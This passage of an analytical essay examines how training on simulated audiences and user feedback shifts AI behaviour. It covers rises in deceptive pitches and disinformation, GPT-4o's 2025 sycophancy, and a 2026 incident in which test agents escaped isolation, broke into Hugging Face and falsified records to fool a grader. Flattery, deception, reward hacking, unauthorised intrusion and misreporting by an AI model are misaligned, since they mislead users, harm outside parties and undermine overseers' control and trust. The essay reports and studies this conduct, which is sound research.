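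The paper's summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement accompanied 188.6% more disinformation and a 16.3% rise in encouragement of harmful behaviour. The two sales figures come from different training methods, and the election figures combine Llama's gain with Qwen's harms. The table gives matched results for text feedback. Its last two columns show the share of messages that misled customers in the sales task, and the share that contained figures missing from the source in the other tasks.

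| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained version | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most of these changes are small. Each percentage is based on 1,024 messages, so Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27. The automatic judge checked the pitches three times and twice flagged the same share before and after training. Llama's posts became more accurate, but Qwen's posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49, an increase too large to attribute to chance. One of these posts said a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article had reported at least 78 deaths.

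Across both training methods, harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, though the size of the increase was less consistent. When El and Zou repeated the work with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misleading pitches and populist language rose again on average, but disinformation in elections didn't. With that audience, Qwen's sales rose 7.8 points without an increase in its share of misleading pitches, which stayed at about 1.2%.

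Another limitation is that El and Zou compared trained models only with untrained ones. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would have been a better control, similar to the neutral version of the arithmetic market. Some of the extra errors might come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of how the winning messages are chosen.

### Adjusting strategy within a run

In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulate a labour market that works like a website for freelancers. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill, and the platform publishes a rating based on the agent's past work. The researchers did not change the agents' instructions or parameters during a run.

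Agents responded quickly to the rules. When the platform revealed the winning prices from the previous round, agents undercut one another, and in a later set of tests the average winning bid was 61% of the client's budget instead of 71%. When pay depended on the quality of the work, a measure of clients' satisfaction rose from 0.31 to 0.66. The experiment provides little evidence about honesty, because the platform calculated the skill ratings itself and agents couldn't misstate them.

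### Whether any value changed

Accuracy at multiplication is mostly an ability. Every agent in the arithmetic market ran on the same unchanged model, and an agent given the original instructions would presumably still score about 37%, as the first agents did. Selection changed how the population behaved without changing the underlying model's default behavior. That distinction may not matter much to customers who get wrong answers.

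The experiment does touch on candour. Every agent submitted an answer in every round, even agents that were wrong nine times in ten. A conscientious bookkeeper who had no time to do the sum would say so. But the agents' instructions called for a number, and a warning would have used tokens, so the result doesn't show how firmly Claude holds to this value.

Invented figures and false bids are closer to dishonesty, though an invented figure can still be a careless mistake, as the extra two deaths may have been. Ying and colleagues have better evidence of intent, because they read the agents' reflections and classified Gemini as choosing to deceive in 80% of its turns. But the instructions in that test explicitly allowed deception, so Gemini was not breaking any rule.

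### Buyers who never receive the product

The simulated buyers seem to judge a pitch much as people do. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People chose the one written after training in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. In the bidding experiment, human experts agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner in 96% of 50 sampled sessions.

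These checks cover only the decision to buy. The people in El and Zou's test said which description would make them more likely to buy, but they never received a watch case that turned out not to be silicone. Real customers can return goods and write reviews, which El and Zou acknowledge could reduce the harm. They also point out that training against simulated customers will resemble the real market more closely if AI assistants do the shopping. That seems right for the first purchase, but an assistant could keep a record of every seller that had misled it.

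### Reputation and repeat custom

Customers who checked answers could reverse the result of the token market. Suppose an agent pays one unit per token and a penalty for each error that customers catch. Going by the final averages, a careful agent writes 443 tokens and is wrong 6% of the time, and a terse one writes 160 tokens and is wrong 90% of the time. The careful agent pays 283 units more for tokens but makes 0.84 fewer errors per round, so it does better once the average penalty per error, caught or not, exceeds 283/0.84, or about 337 units. If each caught error costs 500 units, customers need to catch about two thirds of them. Catching that many is easy for multiplication but much harder for legal or medical advice.

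Reputation may only weakly deter false claims, even when it works as designed. Under the rating formula from Chiu and colleagues, with settings they used and an assumed market average of 0.5, one completely failed job lowers a flawless worker's rating from 0.93 to 0.80. The worker must then bid about 20% less to be as attractive as before. This penalty halves with roughly every four good jobs and totals about 1.4 jobs' pay. If a false claim wins an extra job and the work costs nothing, lying is profitable on average whenever the chance of a failed rating is below about 70%.

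When the researchers linked pay to quality, clients' satisfaction more than doubled even though ratings were already in place, so reputation alone had evidently left a lot of room for improvement.

Other experiments suggest that information about past conduct can improve how agents behave. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only one step of a recipient's history instead of three, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and no longer increased among Gemini agents. They also cite a study by Zhao and colleagues (2024) in which AI agents ran restaurants in a virtual town. Customers gave feedback, and competition improved the food.

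### Whether inherited norms slowed the change

The bidding experiment has the most direct evidence that something restrains agents from deceiving. Ying and colleagues say that the gap between agents with and without permission to deceive vanished once the agents had revised their instructions, but their figures show that it only narrowed. Averaged over the six models, falsehoods appeared in 67% of turns with permission and 48% without it before the revision, and in 76% and 63% after it. Something still restrained the agents without permission, but only weakly.

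The choice of model made a larger difference in the donor game. Under the same rules, Claude agents became more generous and GPT-4o agents became less so. Letting agents spend resources to punish others helped the Claude agents further, but Gemini agents punished so often that they made themselves poorer. These differences could come from human writing in the training data, and also from what each company rewarded after pretraining.

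Most of the messages in El and Zou's experiment stayed accurate after training, but this is weak evidence of restraint. The researchers made only one pass through the training data, and a longer run could have made more of the messages inaccurate. The clearest restriction came from OpenAI, whose fine-tuning service rejected their election data as unsafe but accepted their sales and social media data.

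Researchers would need to train models with different pretraining in the same market to test whether inherited norms slow such changes. The four models that Tice and colleagues built would suit this test well because their pretraining texts differ in how they portray AI. Researchers could train each model on the same simulated customers and count its misleading pitches as its sales rose. If the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI systems began making misleading pitches later than the others, the difference would come from its pretraining text.

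## The record of deployed systems

Companies now give AI systems enough paid work for market pressure to matter, although most US firms still don't use them. The share of firms using AI, as measured by one Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. Large companies are further ahead. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. AI developers probably rely on AI the most. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

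All these figures are self-reported. Firms answered the two surveys, and Anthropic counted its own code. The figures are also a poor guide to how many decisions people leave to AI systems. An agent that decides which debtors to pursue has many more chances to act on a value than one that drafts invoices for a clerk to check.

### Values in ordinary conversations

Anthropic trains Claude to express certain preferred values but says it can't be certain that a model will stick to them. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examines the values Claude expresses in use. The researchers started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on judgement than on fact. Another copy of Claude then listed the values each answer stated or implied. For example, if a user complained that her job didn't suit her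 and Claude suggested ways to reshape it, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers found the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

This produced 3,307 different labels for Claude's values. These were the most common, alongside the most common values that users expressed:

| Rank | Claude's values | Share of conversations | Users' values | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helpfulness | 23.4% | Authenticity | 3.8% |
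| 2 | Professionalism | 22.9% | Efficiency | 2.6% |
| 3 | Transparency | 17.4% | Clarity | 2.2% |
| 4 | Clarity | 16.6% | Professionalism | 1.5% |
| 5 | Thoroughness | 14.3% | Directness | 1.5% |

Claude's percentages are higher partly because the researchers counted users' values only when users stated them outright. Even so, Claude's list seems closer to a set of standards for good work than to a sample of what people care about. Someone could be clear and thorough while caring about almost anything. The rarer labels cover much more of human life and include a counterpart for every value in two standard psychological lists. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects one character from the many a model has learned.

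The less common values depended heavily on the task. Claude tended to express "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice, "historical accuracy" when discussing controversial events and "human agency" when discussing the ethics of technology. Claude can vary in this way and still be consistent, just as a good doctor emphasises different things with a frightened patient and a medical student.

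When users expressed values that Claude could respond to, it supported those values about two thirds of the time and resisted them about 8% of the time. It resisted strongly in 3% of all the conversations, mostly when users wanted harmful or explicit material and expressed values such as "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism". Claude was more likely to state its own values openly when it resisted. In about a fifth of the supportive conversations, it expressed the same value as the user, which could be either good listening or flattery.

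When Claude refuses a user in these conversations, it risks displeasing them, which is the closest it comes to giving something up for a value. But Anthropic trains Claude to refuse in these cases, so a refusal doesn't show that the value came from human writing. Huang and colleagues also warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in conversations because its training emphasises it. In rare cases they found values such as "dominance" and "amorality", and suspected that users had got around Claude's safeguards, which would mean that users can still draw out values the default character doesn't express.

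### Differences between model versions

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compared successive models using 309,815 labelled conversations, divided equally among Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The researchers built four scales from values that tended to appear together. One runs from deference, meaning accommodating the user, to caution about possible harm, and another from warmth to rigour. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

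Opus 4.6 leaned slightly towards deference and Opus 4.7 towards caution, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. If both models' scores are normally distributed with about that standard deviation, a randomly chosen conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one with Opus 4.6 about 59% of the time. Opus 4.7 was also more likely to criticise users' work candidly and warn them of risks they hadn't asked about.

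If commercial pressure made every new model more agreeable, the opposite would have happened. But this is only one step between versions, and models with the same version number also differed. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and Opus 4.6 towards rigour, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Anthropic thinks its decisions about character training probably contributed to such differences, but hasn't traced them to particular decisions.

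The four scales account for only about 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models studied, assigned the labels. It also points out that the results match Anthropic's own descriptions of the models, which isn't independent confirmation.

The differences between languages may be better evidence of inheritance. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that the training text for some languages may include more professional writing, which could carry different values. If so, Claude inherited these traits from the text in each language. But the differences could also arise because Anthropic's later training works less well in languages with less data, and the study doesn't separate the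 two explanations.

Evidence on OpenAI's models is thinner. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) found that the moral intensity of models' language fell across GPT generations, from its highest in GPT-3.5 to its lowest in GPT-4.1 Mini. Training on human feedback is a plausible cause, according to the paper, but its data cover only the models' conversations, not how OpenAI trained them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

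An increase in one deployed model's sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, has a fairly well documented link to commercial feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, covering matters such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. An update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

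A small change in how training signals are weighted can make a previously harmless signal dominate. In an invented example, the main signal scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 1 point higher. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.2. If they have 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. Under the standard formula for reward training, with β at 0.1 and a model that starts out giving each answer half the time, the trained model would give the candid answer 88% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second.

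The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied.

Before OpenAI released the update, a few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday.

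OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later it called the release the wrong decision and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future releases even when tests with users looked good.

In terms of the Price equation, this was mainly biased copying, because OpenAI changed the trait when it made the new version. Users' approval influenced the result both as a reward in training and as a reason for release. Loud complaints led OpenAI to reverse the change within days, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But it did so by restoring the old version, which was easy and doesn't show whether further training could have made the new one candid.

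The episode also does not show that GPT-4o lost a value it had inherited from people. If a reward signal had been limiting flattery, at least some of the model's earlier candour came from post-training.

### Whether users prefer flattery

The earlier test with users suggests that people like flattery in small doses, despite the complaints about GPT-4o. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models questions from people seeking advice, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of these posters that they weren't at fault. In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

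In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers made one version about as sycophantic as commercial models and another less sycophantic. People who talked to the more sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

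This is good evidence that people reward flattery when they judge an answer immediately. It is weaker evidence about which product they would keep using, because the researchers measured intentions rather than return visits. Someone who takes advice not to apologise to her sister may eventually regret it, but her positive rating will already be in the training data by then.

Even a small difference in user retention could matter commercially. Suppose a flattering assistant and a candid one start with the same number of users, and each month the flattering one keeps 92% of its users while the candid one keeps 90%. If no one returns and no new users arrive, the flattering assistant will have about 63% of the remaining users after two years. A developer who copied the more successful product would spread its flattery further.

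Copying the forum's verdicts can't explain the models' flattery, because a model that did so would have told the 2,000 posters that they were wrong. But strangers on Reddit judge harshly, and a friend who heard the same story might be much kinder. Models could have learned some of their flattery from polite human conversation, and training on users' ratings could then have strengthened it.

### Motives in the Hugging Face break-in

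In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents wrote to one another and in their private reasoning. About 95% of the agents used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

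OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that they couldn't complete in the permitted way. These were some of the motives found in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most agents had more than one:

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the test's scoring program | 97 |
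| Finding a solution or other agents' past attempts | 89 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of this behavior looks like an attempt to get a good score. The agents had found a forbidden way to produce correct answers, but they believed that a grader would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers. They were therefore reasoning about how to satisfy a grader that didn't exist, not just repeating a trick that had earned rewards before.

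Students who cheat for a score want the degree or job it brings, whereas these agents could expect to stop running once they had submitted their work. The agents put great effort into falsifying their records to fool the automatic grader. Human cheats usually worry a great deal about being caught by people, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents were thinking about how to avoid this.

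The agents' excuses sound much more human. One recognised that attacking an outside company went beyond its task, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the agents using the message board in that period joined the attack. Agents also pressed one another to keep promises and treated the group as an authority that could approve or forbid a plan.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. This is hard to explain if each agent was only pursuing its own score, though many of those that volunteered thought they had already been disqualified and so had little to lose. Human writing often describes people making sacrifices for their group, and the agents may have picked up this loyalty from it. But according to one researcher, the agents had also been trained in some cases to work with other agents,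 and that training may be enough to explain the behavior.

Ethical norms did sometimes change what agents did. One judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked whether it could email a real researcher for access to data, a second agent vetoed the plan as manipulative, and the first obeyed. But such restraint was rare. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person to misconduct, and none did. One of them excused itself, as human employees sometimes do, by reasoning that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task.

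During the break-in, some agents raised the ethical objection themselves and then carried on, whereas in the *K2-Horizon* episode nobody knew whether the agent saw its useless tests as dishonest. The break-in is therefore strong evidence that a model can represent and voice a norm without acting on it.

The evidence about motives has weaknesses. The investigators had so much text to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They say that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they didn't have time to check its counts of motives carefully. The agents' written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced their actions. And the test gave many agents impossible tasks, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat, so it doesn't show how often agents in ordinary jobs would behave this way.

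### What developers disclose

The investigators couldn't say how training had produced this behaviour, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the research model. The company has said agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May 2026. If attempts that used the boards scored higher, reinforcement learning would have made agents more likely to use them again, much as models learned to cheat in the reward hacking experiments. Outsiders can't check whether this happened. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR wants investigators to be able to trace misconduct to particular training runs.

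METR and Redwood took no payment for the work, and they say the report discloses every other removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* still criticised OpenAI for setting restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access they get after transport accidents.

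Developers also decide which evidence about ordinary conversations becomes public. Anthropic studied its own models and used them to do the labelling. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users had noticed the problem. If a model slowly became less candid and users enjoyed the change, its developer might never explain it publicly, even though it could affect far more people than a failure lasting a few days.

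Even a developer with full access may be unable to isolate the cause of a change in a model's behavior. The April update changed how GPT-4o used feedback, memory and recent data, and OpenAI could say only that each change may have contributed. Testing each change separately would help. Outsiders can compare the training stages of an open model such as Olmo 3, but they can't easily recreate the commercial pressure. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when it withdrew the update, and user ratings had helped change the model.
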